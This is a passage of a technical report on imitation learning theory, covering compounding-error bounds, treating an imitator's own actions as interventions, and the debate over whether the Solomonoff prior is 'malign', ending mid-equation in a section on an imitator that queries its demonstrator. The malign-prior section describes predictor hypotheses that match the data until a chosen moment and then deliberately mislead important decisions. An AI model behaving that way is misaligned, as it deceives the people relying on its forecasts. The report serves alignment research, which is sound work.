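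Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that an imitator trained only on recordings can often avoid the quadratic growth. They train the imitator to give high probability to whole recorded runs, and they count failures by the run instead of by the step. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given situation, the probability that the two disagree at least once in a run is the same whichever of them is acting, because their runs are the same until they first disagree. Accuracy on the demonstrator's runs therefore carries over to the imitator's own runs.

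With N hypotheses and n recorded runs, they prove that the imitator's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

8R · ln(2N/δ) / n, with probability at least 1 − δ,

where R is the largest total reward that a run can earn. The length of the run does not appear. For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses, a million recordings and δ = 1/100, the shortfall is at most about 0.6 percent of R, whether a run lasts ten steps or ten million. The term ln N is the same quantity as the budget ln(1/w(μ)) when all N hypotheses start with equal weight. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the run.

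This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose bound assumes only an error rate per step. An error rate of one in 10,000 over 1,000 steps could mean one mistake in a tenth of all runs, which gives a D of 10 percent, or a thousand mistakes in one run out of 10,000, which gives a D of 0.01 percent. Foster and colleagues limit D directly, so they don't have to assume the worst pattern of mistakes.

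However, the extra factor of T returns if the imitator must learn a separate rule for each step, because ln N then grows with T. If the demonstrator acts randomly and every step can earn a reward, the number of recordings needed can grow as T². Provably, no method avoids this in general, even one that can consult the demonstrator during training.

The demonstrator must also be among the hypotheses. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that otherwise any method that adds up prediction losses step by step can do worse than the best available hypothesis by a factor proportional to the run's length. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that, in practice, errors compound more because of this mismatch than because of a shortage of recordings.

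Errors can grow even faster in robotic control. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the error can grow as 2^T if the imitator looks only at the current state. Using past states as well provably reduces the growth.

Another difficult case is a demonstrator who sometimes slips. If slips occur on 1 percent of steps, only about one in 23,000 runs of 1,000 steps has no slips. Copying the demonstrator with the slips included is no harder than before. But Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that the number of recordings needed to match the demonstrator's performance without the slips can grow exponentially with the length of the run. If the imitator can ask the same fallible demonstrator about the situations it reaches, the number grows only polynomially.

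All this work relies on fresh starts. Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that a driver who gets a new car after every crash can start afresh, but a driver with only one car can't. A sales representative can't restart a relationship with a client either. A Solomonoff imitator faces this harder case because it has a single history that never resets.

### When an imitator's own actions count as evidence

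Better forecasts reduce compounding error. They do not solve a second problem, which arises when the demonstrator knows something that the history doesn't record.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the demonstrator where the prize is, and the demonstrator always opens that box. The imitator has learned from many recordings of this but doesn't receive the tip. It correctly forecasts that the demonstrator would open either box with probability 1/2, so it draws one at random. Suppose it draws box 1 and adds that action to the history. Bayes' rule now gives

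P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = (1/2 · 1) / (1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0) = 1.

The imitator now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, but the true chance is still 1/2. If it had drawn box 2, the same calculation would have given probability 1 to the prize being there. The calculation would be correct if the demonstrator had opened the box, because the demonstrator's choice depends on where the prize is, but the imitator's choice depended only on a random draw.

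The example also limits an earlier argument. When we compared a history's probability under the imitator and under the demonstrator, the probabilities of the observations cancelled because the world responded to both in the same way. Here, the demonstrator always finds the prize after opening box 1 and the imitator finds it half the time, so they don't cancel. An imitator can match the demonstrator's action probabilities perfectly and still get different results, unless the history contains whatever the demonstrator knows about the world.

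The remedy for the false certainty is to treat the imitator's own actions as interventions, meaning choices imposed on the world from outside the model. Suppose each hypothesis ν gives probabilities for both actions and observations. If own actions count as evidence, the posterior weight of ν is proportional to

w(ν) · Π ν(aₜ | hₜ) · ν(oₜ | hₜ aₜ), multiplied over all steps t.

If they count as interventions, we leave out the factors for those actions:

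w(ν) · Π ν(oₜ | hₜ aₜ), multiplied over all steps t.

Each hypothesis's forecast of the result still depends on the action, but its weight does not depend on how well it predicted the action itself. In the box example, opening box 1 leaves the probabilities at 1/2 each, and seeing the prize or the frog then shows which hypothesis is true. The imitator in our original set-up used the first formula for its action forecasts. The imitator in Cohen and colleagues' 2021 paper updates its model of the demonstrator only on actions that the demonstrator chose.

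Over many steps, the mistake can also change what the imitator does. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The demonstrator knows which machine is best and plays it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent of the time. Suppose machine 1 is the best, but the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds of "machine 3 is best" against "machine 1 is best" by 3, because machine 3 would lose 25 percent of the time if it were best and 75 percent of the time if machine 1 were. If the imitator also counts its own play as evidence, it multiplies the odds by 6, because the demonstrator would choose machine 3 six times as often if it were best. Playing machine 3 and losing then doubles these odds.

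The paper reports three runs of twenty plays for each rule. When the imitator treated its own actions as evidence, it settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. It did better when it treated them as interventions, and was playing the best machine most of the time by the end of all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains why the results differ.

Language models show a related effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible. For a text predictor, earlier errors are evidence that the writer makes errors, regardless of who made them. Models that reasoned before answering did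 not show this effect.

A Bayesian imitator can leave factors out of a formula, but a neural network trained on recordings has no separate factors to remove. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the network choose an action during training, then penalising it if it gave a low probability to the action the demonstrator would have chosen in its place. This resembles DAgger but serves a different purpose. When the demonstrator has information hidden from the network, the network needs this correction no matter how much data it has or how well it predicts.

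Recordings alone cannot supply the correction. Suppose the demonstrator opened box 1 in a recording and the network, in training, opens box 2. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording that starts with box 2 is no substitute, because in that recording the prize was in box 2. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone. They also noted that the problem hardly matters when the observations soon reveal what the demonstrator knew.

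### The cost of ignoring one's own actions

An imitator that treats its own actions as interventions avoids false certainty, but it can also become much more likely to take a rare action at some point. The following example is original to this report.

Suppose an imitator gives weight 0.99 to the hypothesis that the demonstrator always chooses A, and 0.01 to the hypothesis that the demonstrator always chooses B. The world's responses fit both hypotheses equally well, so observing them never helps distinguish the two. The imitator then acts alone for 100 steps.

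If the imitator's own actions count as evidence, it in effect draws one hypothesis at the start and follows it to the end. Its first action is A with probability 0.99. Choosing A rules out the always-B hypothesis, so every later action is also A. The chance that the imitator ever chooses B is 1 percent, and in that case it chooses B all hundred times.

If its own actions count as interventions, the weights stay at 0.99 and 0.01 throughout, as if the imitator drew a new hypothesis at every step. The chance of at least one B is then

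1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 percent.

The expected number of B's is exactly 1 under both rules, which differ only in how the B's are spread. Drawing afresh at each step is safer if B does harm only when it is repeated constantly. But if a single B wires a client's savings to a stranger, drawing afresh makes that loss 63 times as likely.

The example also shows why the convergence theorem no longer applies. Suppose the demonstrator always chooses A. The theorem would limit the imitator's total error over all steps to ln(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats. But an imitator that ignores its own actions incurs an error of that size at every step, so after 100 steps its total error is 100 times the limit, and it keeps growing without bound.

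Seeing the demonstrator take action A once would rule out the always-B hypothesis. The imitator can therefore learn safely from actions as long as some of them are the demonstrator's.

### A coin flip decides who acts

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) uses this fact to recover a finite total for an imitator that acts. The theorem combines the universal mixture with the rule that the imitator's own actions are not evidence, and adds a procedure for deciding who writes each action.

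We can picture a long list of questions, each followed by a space for an answer. Before each answer, a coin flip decides whether the demonstrator or the imitator writes it. If the demonstrator writes it, the imitator sees the answer and updates its weights. If the imitator writes it, it draws an answer from its forecast and doesn't treat that answer as evidence. The imitator fixes its forecast before it sees the result of the flip, so the forecast is the same in both cases. The coin may be biased, and its bias may change with the visible history.

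In Ortega's set-up, the demonstrator is part of the world, so μ here stands for a single program that produces both the demonstrator's actions and everything else the imitator observes.

The proof has two parts. Let Δᵢ be the divergence KL(μ||ξ) between the two forecasts for action i. The history before the action fixes Δᵢ, so it doesn't depend on how the coin lands. Let ρᵢ be the probability that the imitator writes the action. On average, action i then adds ρᵢ · Δᵢ to the imitator's total error and (1 − ρᵢ) · Δᵢ to the total for actions that the demonstrator writes. The first amount is ρᵢ/(1 − ρᵢ) times the second. If this ratio never exceeds some number r, then

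expected total over the imitator's actions ≤ r · expected total over the demonstrator's actions.

Ortega calls this step the transfer lemma. It turns a fact about actions the imitator only watched into a fact about actions it took.

The other part limits the demonstrator's total by a constant C = ln(1/w(μ)). The argument is the familiar one from dominance, applied only to what the world writes. The imitator's own actions drop out of the ratio between μ and ξ because neither side scores them. Everything left in the ratio comes from μ, so each term is again a KL divergence that can't be negative on average. This repairs the step that failed when the imitator chose its own actions. Together, the two parts give

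expected Σ KL(μ||ξ) over all the imitator's actions ≤ r · C.

Suppose the imitator takes 90 percent of the actions, so r = 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the program for the demonstrator and the rest of the world together is 1,000 bits long, C is about 693 nats and the limit is about 6,240. If the demonstrator has exactly one correct action each time, this also limits the expected number of wrong actions the imitator takes, even over an endless run. If the imitator takes 99 percent of the actions, r is 99 and the limit rises to about 68,600. The guarantee weakens as the demonstrator acts less often, and there is no guarantee if the demonstrator never acts.

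In the example with A and B, r = 9 and C = ln(1/0.99), so the theorem's limit is 0.09 nats. The imitator writes an average of nine actions before the demonstrator first writes one, and each adds 0.01 nats, so the total here exactly equals the limit. The chance that the imitator ever chooses B is about 8 percent, even over an endless run. Without the demonstrator, it was 63 percent over 100 steps and would approach 100 percent over longer runs.

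### What the theorem assumes and leaves out

The proof depends most heavily on the coin flip being independent, given the visible history, of what the demonstrator would do next. This would fail if the demonstrator were a supervising driver who took the wheel whenever the right action was to brake hard. The imitator would then drive only when something else was called for, so the demonstrator's actions would no longer be a fair sample of what the imitator should do.

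The history must also not reveal the result of the flip in advance, because ρᵢ would then be 0 or 1, and at 1 the ratio ρᵢ/(1 − ρᵢ) is infinite. This requirement excludes the most common way of using an imitator, in which the demonstrator acts during training and the imitator acts alone afterwards. It also excludes our original set-up, where the imitator takes over for good after k actions.

Realisability is a stronger assumption here than in the passive case, because the hypotheses must include a program for the demonstrator and the rest of the world together. That program must also be a single rule whose probabilities add up to 1. C depends on the complexity of everything the imitator observes, which may be far greater than the complexity of the demonstrator alone.

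Even when all these assumptions hold, the theorem bounds KL(demonstrator||imitator), the same direction as in passive prediction, though now on histories the imitator helped to produce. The opposite direction can still be infinite, as in the example with A and B. The theorem does guarantee a low chance of any wrong action when r · C is well below 1, as it is in that example. For a demonstrator of realistic complexity, r · C would be at least in the thousands, which is far too large for that guarantee.

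The theorem also compares the imitator with what the demonstrator would do next in the history that the imitator has already helped to create. If a bad recommendation makes a client leave the travel agency, the theorem from then on compares the imitator with an employee who has already lost that client. It doesn't compare the chance of losing the client with the chance if the employee had made every recommendation. Ortega states that these results are not safety guarantees, because they do not control the consequences of the actions.

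## Could the best-scoring hypotheses be ones that set out to mislead?

In the three-program example, the program that switched from A to B started with less weight because it needed extra bits to specify the switch. The same disadvantage seems to protect an imitator from hypotheses that match the demonstrator for years and then diverge. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this protection can fail. If a program simulates a universe in which intelligent beings evolve, those beings can choose when the program's predictions diverge, and the program needs no extra bits to specify their choice.

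A misleading hypothesis predicts correctly until a chosen moment and then gives wrong predictions intended to have an effect. Christiano thought that such hypotheses probably hold the largest share of the universal mixture whenever someone uses it for an important decision. People who agree call the universal prior "malign". Most of the debate has taken place on internet forums. LessWrong's topic page *Malign Prior Arguments*, last updated in February 2026, still defines the subject as variations on Christiano's argument.

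### The argument step by step

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, worked the argument out in more detail. It runs as follows.

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few fixed rules.
2. If such a universe runs for long enough, reasoners with goals may evolve in it and gain control of much of it. The universal prior ignores running time, so the program can run for as long as this takes.
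3. To make predictions, the program also needs a reading rule, such as "record this cell every million steps". The reasoners can work out that their physics is simple, and that short programs therefore simulate them. They can also work out which reading rules are shortest, and control what those rules would record.
4. The reasoners look for places in other universes where someone relies on a universal predictor for an important decision. They simulate those places and write out the data that the predictor will receive.
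5. Programs that read this output predict the data correctly, so they keep their weight while other hypotheses drop out.
6. When a decision matters enough to the reasoners, they write something false. This changes the forecast, and the decision may change with it.

Only step 5 follows from a theorem, Bayes' rule. The proof that the Game of Life can carry out any computation supports step 1. The other steps are informal conjectures about what would evolve, what it would want and what it could find out.

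In 2018, Vlad Mikulik separated the argument's logic from the story about evolved civilisations. The premise is that, for some strings, describing a reasoner who decides to output the string takes fewer bits than describing the process that really generates it. If so, it follows arithmetically that the reasoner's program supplies most of that string's prior probability. The story about civilisations is one way to support the premise. Mikulik found the premise plausible for some strings but doubted that it holds for most. He also doubted that the reasoners would have a motive if they believed that nobody acts on the true universal prior.

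### Counting the bits

An honest program for the demonstrator's actions could simulate our universe and read off what the demonstrator does. Its length would be roughly

bits for our universe + bits to locate the demonstrator.

The corresponding sum for a misleading program is

bits for the reasoners' universe + bits for the reading rule + bits for the choice of target.

The last term is there because the reasoners have many possible targets. If they choose one at random, with a 1/1,000 chance of choosing our data, the program gives our data a thousandth of the probability it otherwise would. Making the program 10 bits longer would have about the same effect.

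Locating the demonstrator may take many bits, because the program must specify one planet, one person and one way of recording that person's actions. The reasoners choose from a much smaller set, the places where someone is using a predictor for something important. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that specifying each universe takes 100 bits and locating the demonstrator takes another 100, so the honest program totals 200 bits. If the misleading program needs 30 bits for the reading rule and 50 for the choice of target, it totals 180 bits and starts with about a million times as much weight.

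Xu tries to estimate how many bits the reasoners save. The length of a program depends on the choice of universal machine, so the reasoners can ignore every predictor whose machine makes their universe complicated to describe. Xu guesses that this leaves between one universe in a million and one in a billion, which saves 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, ignoring the rest saves another 10 bits. Participants in the debate call this kind of saving the anthropic update, because the reasoners infer who might be running them from the fact that they exist.

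Xu estimates the length of such a hypothesis using programs from people who compete to write the shortest code. Their versions of the Game of Life range from 96 bytes down to 6, depending on the language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 bytes for the reading rule, for a total of about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The figure for the starting pattern is the weakest, because although small patterns that grow forever are known, it is a guess that one of this size would produce intelligent life.

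Xu then argues that these 1,000 bytes are small compared with the data. Someone using the prior for an important decision would have at least a megabyte of observations, so the surviving programs would be at least a million bytes long. This comparison seems to overstate the reasoners' chances, because the honest program must account for the same megabyte. Only the difference in length affects the odds, and being ten bytes longer would reduce the reasoners' relative weight by a factor of about 10²⁴.

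An honest hypothesis may also be able to use the reasoners' shortcut. Michael Cohen, lead author on the imitation papers discussed earlier, pointed out that a short program could search simulated universes for important uses of a predictor and output the data found there. This would save the same bits without involving reasoners who might depart from accurate prediction. Cohen guessed that this program would take about 30 bits and the route through evolved reasoners about 96, including 40 for correctly guessing how to control the output. On those figures, the honest shortcut has 2⁶⁶ times the weight.

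Christiano replied that a search for important predictions is unlikely to be the shortest search available. Searching for some conspicuous pattern should take fewer bits, and advanced reasoners could make such a pattern deliberately. Cohen then lowered the 40 bits to 25, which still left a gap of 51. These figures are guesses with wide margins, and the original range for the 40-bit figure was 18 to 150.

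Charlie Steiner made a similar comparison in 2022. His initial intuition was that the reasoners would lose, because there are too few simple universes to manipulate all the complicated ones. He ended up about 85 percent confident in the opposite answer, though he called his estimates wild.

### What a difference of 100 bits would do to an imitator

The argument applies directly to predictions of people. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a predictor that forecasts what a person will write after thinking in a sealed room for a year. Xu's example is a predictor of what someone will type next. It could simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, or the entire universe from its beginning. Simulating the universe may take the shortest program of the three, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than the Earth did. A fourth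 option is to simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

Suppose only two hypotheses remain, one honest and one misleading, and both have predicted every action so far with certainty. Their posterior odds then equal their prior odds. The table gives the chance that the imitator follows the misleading hypothesis at the step where the two first disagree.

| Length of the misleading program | Chance of following it |
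|---|---|
| 100 bits longer | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 20 bits longer | about 1 in a million |
| Equal | 1/2 |
| 20 bits shorter | all but about 1 in a million |
| 100 bits shorter | all but about 1 in 10³⁰ |

The convergence theorem allows even the case in the last row. If the honest program is 1,000 bits long and the misleading one is 900, the departure adds about 69 nats to the predictor's log loss, well within the theorem's bound of 693 nats.

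A predictor that only watches the demonstrator would recover immediately, because the demonstrator's real action would rule out the misleading hypothesis, but an imitator that acts alone never sees that action. It therefore isn't corrected in this way, whether or not it counts its own actions as evidence.

### Does a misleading program contain a shorter honest one?

A misleading program has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to do something else. Deleting the second part would seem to leave a shorter, honest program. Cohen defended this view in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post that presented the paper on online imitation. The view was his best guess, and he described his work on misleading hypotheses as a precaution in case it is wrong.

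Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a program can generate another program and then run it. For example, a few lines of code could go through all possible programs in order until one passes a certain test, and the one that passes might be a million bits long. In the same way, a short program could produce a long model of the demonstrator and then run it.

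If X is a simulated universe, keeping X and removing only the decision to depart from the true forecast could make the program longer. The reasoners in that universe find the good model, and no separate line of code contains their motive. An honest program would have to specify where in the universe they compute their true forecast. That description could be long, whereas the reasoners deliberately put their final output where a short rule will find it. Christiano regarded the central question as whether we can always extract the honest reasoning without lengthening the program. If we could, the simplest model would already be safe.

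Cohen also offered a regress argument. Suppose a misleading program outscores the true program on data the true program generated. If the misleading program had generated the data instead, it seems that a second misleading program should outscore it, then a third should outscore the second, and so on without end. Christiano answered that the first misleading program gains its advantage by replacing a crude prior with a better one, and that there is no reason to expect a second program to make the same gain.

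Neither side proved anything about the programs' actual lengths. Christiano noted that if models of a person are a trillion bits long, it would be unsurprising for the honest model to be 100 bits longer than a misleading one. That difference is only one part in ten billion, but it is enough to move an imitator to the bottom row of the table. There could also be about 2¹⁰⁰ misleading programs shorter than the honest one, which matters for an imitator that relies on asking for help.

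### Could the reasoners find the right target?

Even if the bit count favours the reasoners, they still have to find a way to affect the predictor. Cohen objected that they cannot observe what their program outputs. For every program that prints 1 when a certain cell is on, an equally long program prints 0 when that cell is on. However intelligent the reasoners are, they can therefore only guess what message they are sending and whether any reading rule records the place they have chosen.

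Christiano accepted that most of the reasoners' attempts would fail. But very few reading rules happen to record one particular camera on Earth either, and the argument depends only on which group has more weight. The reasoners can also use many places at once, such as the most energetic events in their universe or the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter. Guessing whether "on" means 1 or 0 takes only one bit. Cohen responded that acting on such guesses isn't sensible for someone pursuing a goal, and that the bits needed to make the reasoners do it at every stage add up.

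Timing raises a similar problem. The simplest reading rules start at the beginning of the universe, long before any reasoners exist. Xu, following Christiano, replies that the honest program also has to start reading at a late and rather arbitrary time. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions, so a late start need not add much to a program's length.

Nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) raises a different objection. No program can compute the universal prior, so reasoners inside a program can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. At best, they can simulate someone who uses a computable substitute. This creates two difficulties.

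The substitute would have to run many programs, including the one that contains the reasoners. Their simulation would then contain a copy of their own universe, running much more slowly because the computer would also have to simulate everything around it. By the time the simulation reached the moment when the predictor read their output, that moment would already have passed for the reasoners.

People who need answers would also choose a practical substitute that favours fast programs. A program that simulates a whole universe is slow, so the substitute would give it little weight. The reasoners could thus influence the true universal prior but not the substitute, even though the substitute's users are the only ones they could simulate.

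One reply in the same discussion was that influence doesn't require a complete simulation. An expert competing with nine others to advise a government can guess what will persuade it without simulating it. Similarly, chess programs play well with only a crude model of how the opponent will respond several moves ahead. On this view, the reasoners could use general arguments about which civilisations exist and what they would predict.

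nostalgebraist answered that small errors of approximation can change the whole character of a problem. The simulated predictor contains simulated reasoners, who must approximate a predictor in turn, and each level may be cruder than the one before. Other participants suggested a mathematical device called a reflective oracle, which gives consistent random answers to questions about systems that contain the oracle itself. They disagreed about whether the reasoners could send a useful message in that setting or only random noise, and agreed that the question needs a proper mathematical model. Until someone supplies one, step 4 remains among the least secure parts of the argument.

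Another objection is that the reasoners may lack a motive to influence the prior. Simulating other universes takes computing power that they could use for something else, and reasoners with opposite goals might cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that one simple universe may have far more weight than its competitors. Even a hundred equally strong groups could agree to act with a probability of 1 percent each, so that each can expect a hundredth of the gains. Xu also considers that everyone might recognise the danger and refuse to use the prior, which would leave nothing to gain from influencing it.

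### Does the argument depend on Solomonoff's prior?

David Matolcsi (2024) gives a version of the argument that doesn't use short programs in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. In his story, people must decide whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or accept its demands. They ask a highly intelligent and honest predictor how likely their president is to approve of each choice ten years later. By ordinary reasoning, they would win the war and be glad of it.

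But the predictor reasons that simulations of itself at such a moment take little compute, so it is more likely to be in one than in the real world. It also concludes that most civilisations able to run such simulations have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. These civilisations would show the predictor a satisfied president after a surrender and a dissatisfied one after a war, so it forecasts that surrender will lead to approval. This argument relies on the number of simulations, whereas Christiano's version relied on short programs.

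Matolcsi argues that the people should have asked for expected values instead of probabilities. A choice in the real world may affect a large part of the universe, while a choice in a brief simulation affects almost nothing. If the predictor weighted each possibility by how much the choice would affect, the real world would outweigh the simulations, even though there are more of them. This remedy is hard to apply to an imitator, because it draws its actions from the probabilities themselves.

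In a review of Xu's post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that the danger affects any sufficiently powerful predictor that is biased toward simple explanations and models the world from its own point of view. Such a predictor's hypotheses need bridge rules, which connect the laws of a universe to the data the predictor receives. Misleading hypotheses have an advantage because the reasoners have deliberately made those hypotheses' bridge rules short.

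This point about bridge rules helped change Cole Wyeth's mind (*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, 2025). Wyeth had thought that if a good predictor gives weight to the possibility that it is in a simulation, people should take that possibility seriously too, in which case nobody is being misled. But Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is running on a computer. Its prior also allows for data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. An honest hypothesis must therefore use bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a decision-maker. The reasoners' hypothesis can leave out most of those bits, because the reasoners care only about decision-makers.

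Wyeth quotes a comparison by the computer engineer Wei Dai, in which the two universes have the same physics and differ only in their starting conditions. The physics then cancels, leaving only the starting conditions and the address of the data to compare. Dai adds that an advanced civilisation could run a trillion simulations of ours, each with about as much weight as the original. But in a prefix-free language the weights of all the addresses within one universe add up to at most 1, so the total weight of the copies cannot exceed the weight of the universe that contains them.

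Wyeth also argues that the danger declines with time. A hypothesis that predicts an intervention at a certain moment has to specify that moment, and few moments have short descriptions. Fewer than 1,024, for example, have descriptions of under 10 bits. Each moment that passes without an intervention counts against the hypotheses that predicted one then. Dai answers that the simulators can keep starting new simulations from the latest real data, so that their combined weight doesn't fall. Wyeth still expects the predictor to learn eventually, but concedes that this could take many years and that the risk would be greatest around important decisions.

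Wyeth found no obvious logical flaw in the argument but still guessed that the prior is not malign in practice. For the argument to work, the reasoners' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have plenty of computing power to spare, and its inhabitants must care about universes they can never visit. Steiner accepts that the prior is malign but concluded that it is not a big deal, and Matolcsi doubts that any of this will matter in the near future. Since nobody can run Solomonoff induction, the practical risk depends on whether real predictors share the features that Kosoy lists.

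### Changing the prior

If the trouble comes from programs that run for a very long time, an obvious remedy is to penalise running time. The speed prior does this by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the time adds one bit. A program that takes 10³⁰ times as many steps as another gets an extra penalty of about 100 bits, which is only as large as the difference Christiano thought might separate the honest and misleading programs.

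The penalty also falls on honest hypotheses that simulate our universe. Xu also reports an objection from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. A fast program may search for another program to do the prediction, and requiring that second program to be fast can slow the search. The fastest method overall may therefore run a program that isn't especially fast and that could have goals of its own.

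A stricter version considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. One participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post favoured this because a computer could in principle run it, and because a version of the convergence theorem still holds for any demonstrator within the limits. A critic replied that the theorem bounds only the total error, so a misleading program can still make its first false prediction arbitrarily late. The time limit would also exclude any full simulation of our universe, leaving only programs that take shortcuts, some of which might be reasoners.

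Xu also suggests keeping the universal prior but choosing the universal machine at random, using precise historical data that would take a lot of computation to simulate. The reasoners couldn't tell which machine to target, so they would lose the 20 to 30 bits they save by specialising. This works only if they can't simulate the history accurately and reasoners in different universes can't coordinate to cover all the possible machines.

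Kosoy proposed a mixed prior in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, aimed at the bridge rules. It builds each hypothesis in two stages:

1. Draw a program from the universal prior to play the part of physics. It should be short but may be slow.
2. Draw a number n, with probability proportional to 1/n^(1+α) for some small α, and then a random finite automaton with n states. An automaton of this kind is a simple machine with no memory beyond its current state. It turns the output of the physics program into predictions, so it plays the part of the bridge rules.

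Because α is small, large automata are common. Every hypothesis can therefore use quite complicated bridge rules, as long as they are fast, and the reasoners gain little by making theirs short. Kosoy thought this could become a theorem but offered only a sketch.

Christiano had tried something similar and found a loophole. The physics program could run every possible computation and leave the bridge rules to select the wanted one, with no apparent penalty. Kosoy replied that the penalty is large, because to pick out a program of n bits, the random automaton must happen to contain about n particular states, which is much less likely than drawing the program directly from the universal prior.

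Christiano worried more broadly that bridge rules are only one of the prior's weaknesses. The reasoners inside its hypotheses may also choose a better programming language or better understand which decisions are important, and any remaining gap could give them an advantage. He preferred a predictor that could find any improvement the reasoners had found, so that they would have no advantage. Kosoy had several ideas for building such a predictor but described them as nowhere near a solution.

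## Can an imitator that asks for help keep bad events unlikely?

One way to deal with misleading hypotheses is to change the prior. In their 2021 paper on online imitation, Cohen and colleagues instead kept the prior and changed what the imitator does when plausible hypotheses disagree. Their imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. With the remaining probability it makes a query, which means the demonstrator acts instead for that step. They proved that this rule puts an upper limit on the probability of a bad event, and that the limit holds from the first step of a single history that never restarts.

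Asking for help takes up the demonstrator's time. The imitator asked few questions in a small simulation, but the proven upper bounds on how many it could ask are astronomically large.

### How the imitator decides whether to ask

The imitator does four things at every step.

1. It computes the posterior weight of each hypothesis ν, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose. After a history h, w(ν | h) is proportional to w(ν) · Π ν(aₖ | hₖ), multiplied over the queried steps k.
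2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and forms a top set. A hypothesis belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The designer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. The top set never holds more than 1/α hypotheses.
3. For each action a, it finds m(a), the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to a. It takes action a with probability m(a).
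4. These probabilities add up to less than 1 unless the whole top set agrees. With the remaining probability, θ = 1 − Σ m(a), it queries the demonstrator.

The method works with any list of hypotheses, finite or infinite. If the list contains only programs that run in linear time, a computer can carry out the whole procedure.

### An example with two hypotheses

Suppose there are two actions and two hypotheses, called steady and loose, and α is 0.01. Both hypotheses are in the top set.

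| | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Steady hypothesis, weight 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Loose hypothesis, weight 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weighted average | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The minimum probabilities add up to 0.7, so the imitator queries with probability 0.3. If the steady hypothesis correctly describes the demonstrator, B happens with probability 0.1 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.13. An imitator that sampled from the weighted average would choose B with probability 0.19.

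The query probability depends on how far the hypotheses disagree, not on their weights, so it stays at 0.3 until one of them leaves the top set. The loose hypothesis leaves when its weight falls below 1 percent. If the steady hypothesis is the demonstrator, this usually happens after fewer than 20 queries, spread over about 60 steps. The imitator then stops querying and copies the demonstrator exactly.

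The rule also helps with an earlier example, in which an imitator gave weight 0.99 to "always A" and 0.01 to "always B". An imitator that ignored its own actions had a 63 percent chance of choosing B within 100 steps. With α = 0.001, the minimum probability is 0 for both actions, so the new imitator queries immediately. The demonstrator chooses A, which rules out "always B", so the imitator never chooses B.

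With α = 0.02, however, "always B" would not be in the top set. The imitator would choose A forever without asking, even if the demonstrator always chose B. α is safe only if it is smaller than the demonstrator's weight, which the designer doesn't know.

### Why impossible actions stay impossible

The guarantees require the demonstrator's own hypothesis, μ, to stay in the top set. Cohen and colleagues prove that

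probability that μ ever leaves the top set ≤ α / w(μ).

The proof tracks the quantity 1/w(μ | h). In the two-hypothesis example, with the steady hypothesis as the demonstrator, it starts at 1/0.7, or 1.43. If a query returns A, which has probability 0.9, it falls to 1.29. If the query returns B, it rises to 2.71. The average, weighted by probability, is still 1.43. In general, the expected value of this quantity never rises, so if it starts at 1.43, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1.43 percent. The hypothesis μ can leave the top set only if its weight falls to 0.01, which puts the quantity at 100, so the chance that μ ever leaves is also at most 1.43 percent.

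While μ is in the top set, m(a) can't be larger than μ(a). Once we include the queries, the total probability of action a is

m(a) + θ · μ(a) ≤ (1 + θ) · μ(a).

An action that the demonstrator would never take therefore has probability zero. A misleading hypothesis can cause a query by giving a low probability to a good action, but it can't make a bad action more likely. Over an endless run, the chance that the imitator ever takes an action the demonstrator never would is at most α/w(μ), whereas the ordinary mixture had no such limit.

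The inequality also covers disasters that a single rare action would cause. If the demonstrator would take such an action with probability at most one in a billion in every situation, the imitator's probability is at most two in a billion per step, because θ is at most 1. Over a million steps, the imitator's chance of disaster is at most 0.2 percent plus α/w(μ).

### Limits on queries and on longer events

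Some bad events build up over many steps, as when a client slowly loses patience. The factors 1 + θ then multiply, so if θ were 0.3 for 60 steps, their product would be about 7 million. To limit the probability of such events, we need a limit on how much the imitator queries.

Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected Σ θ³ ≤ S, where S = (number of actions) · (24/w(μ) + 12) / α³,

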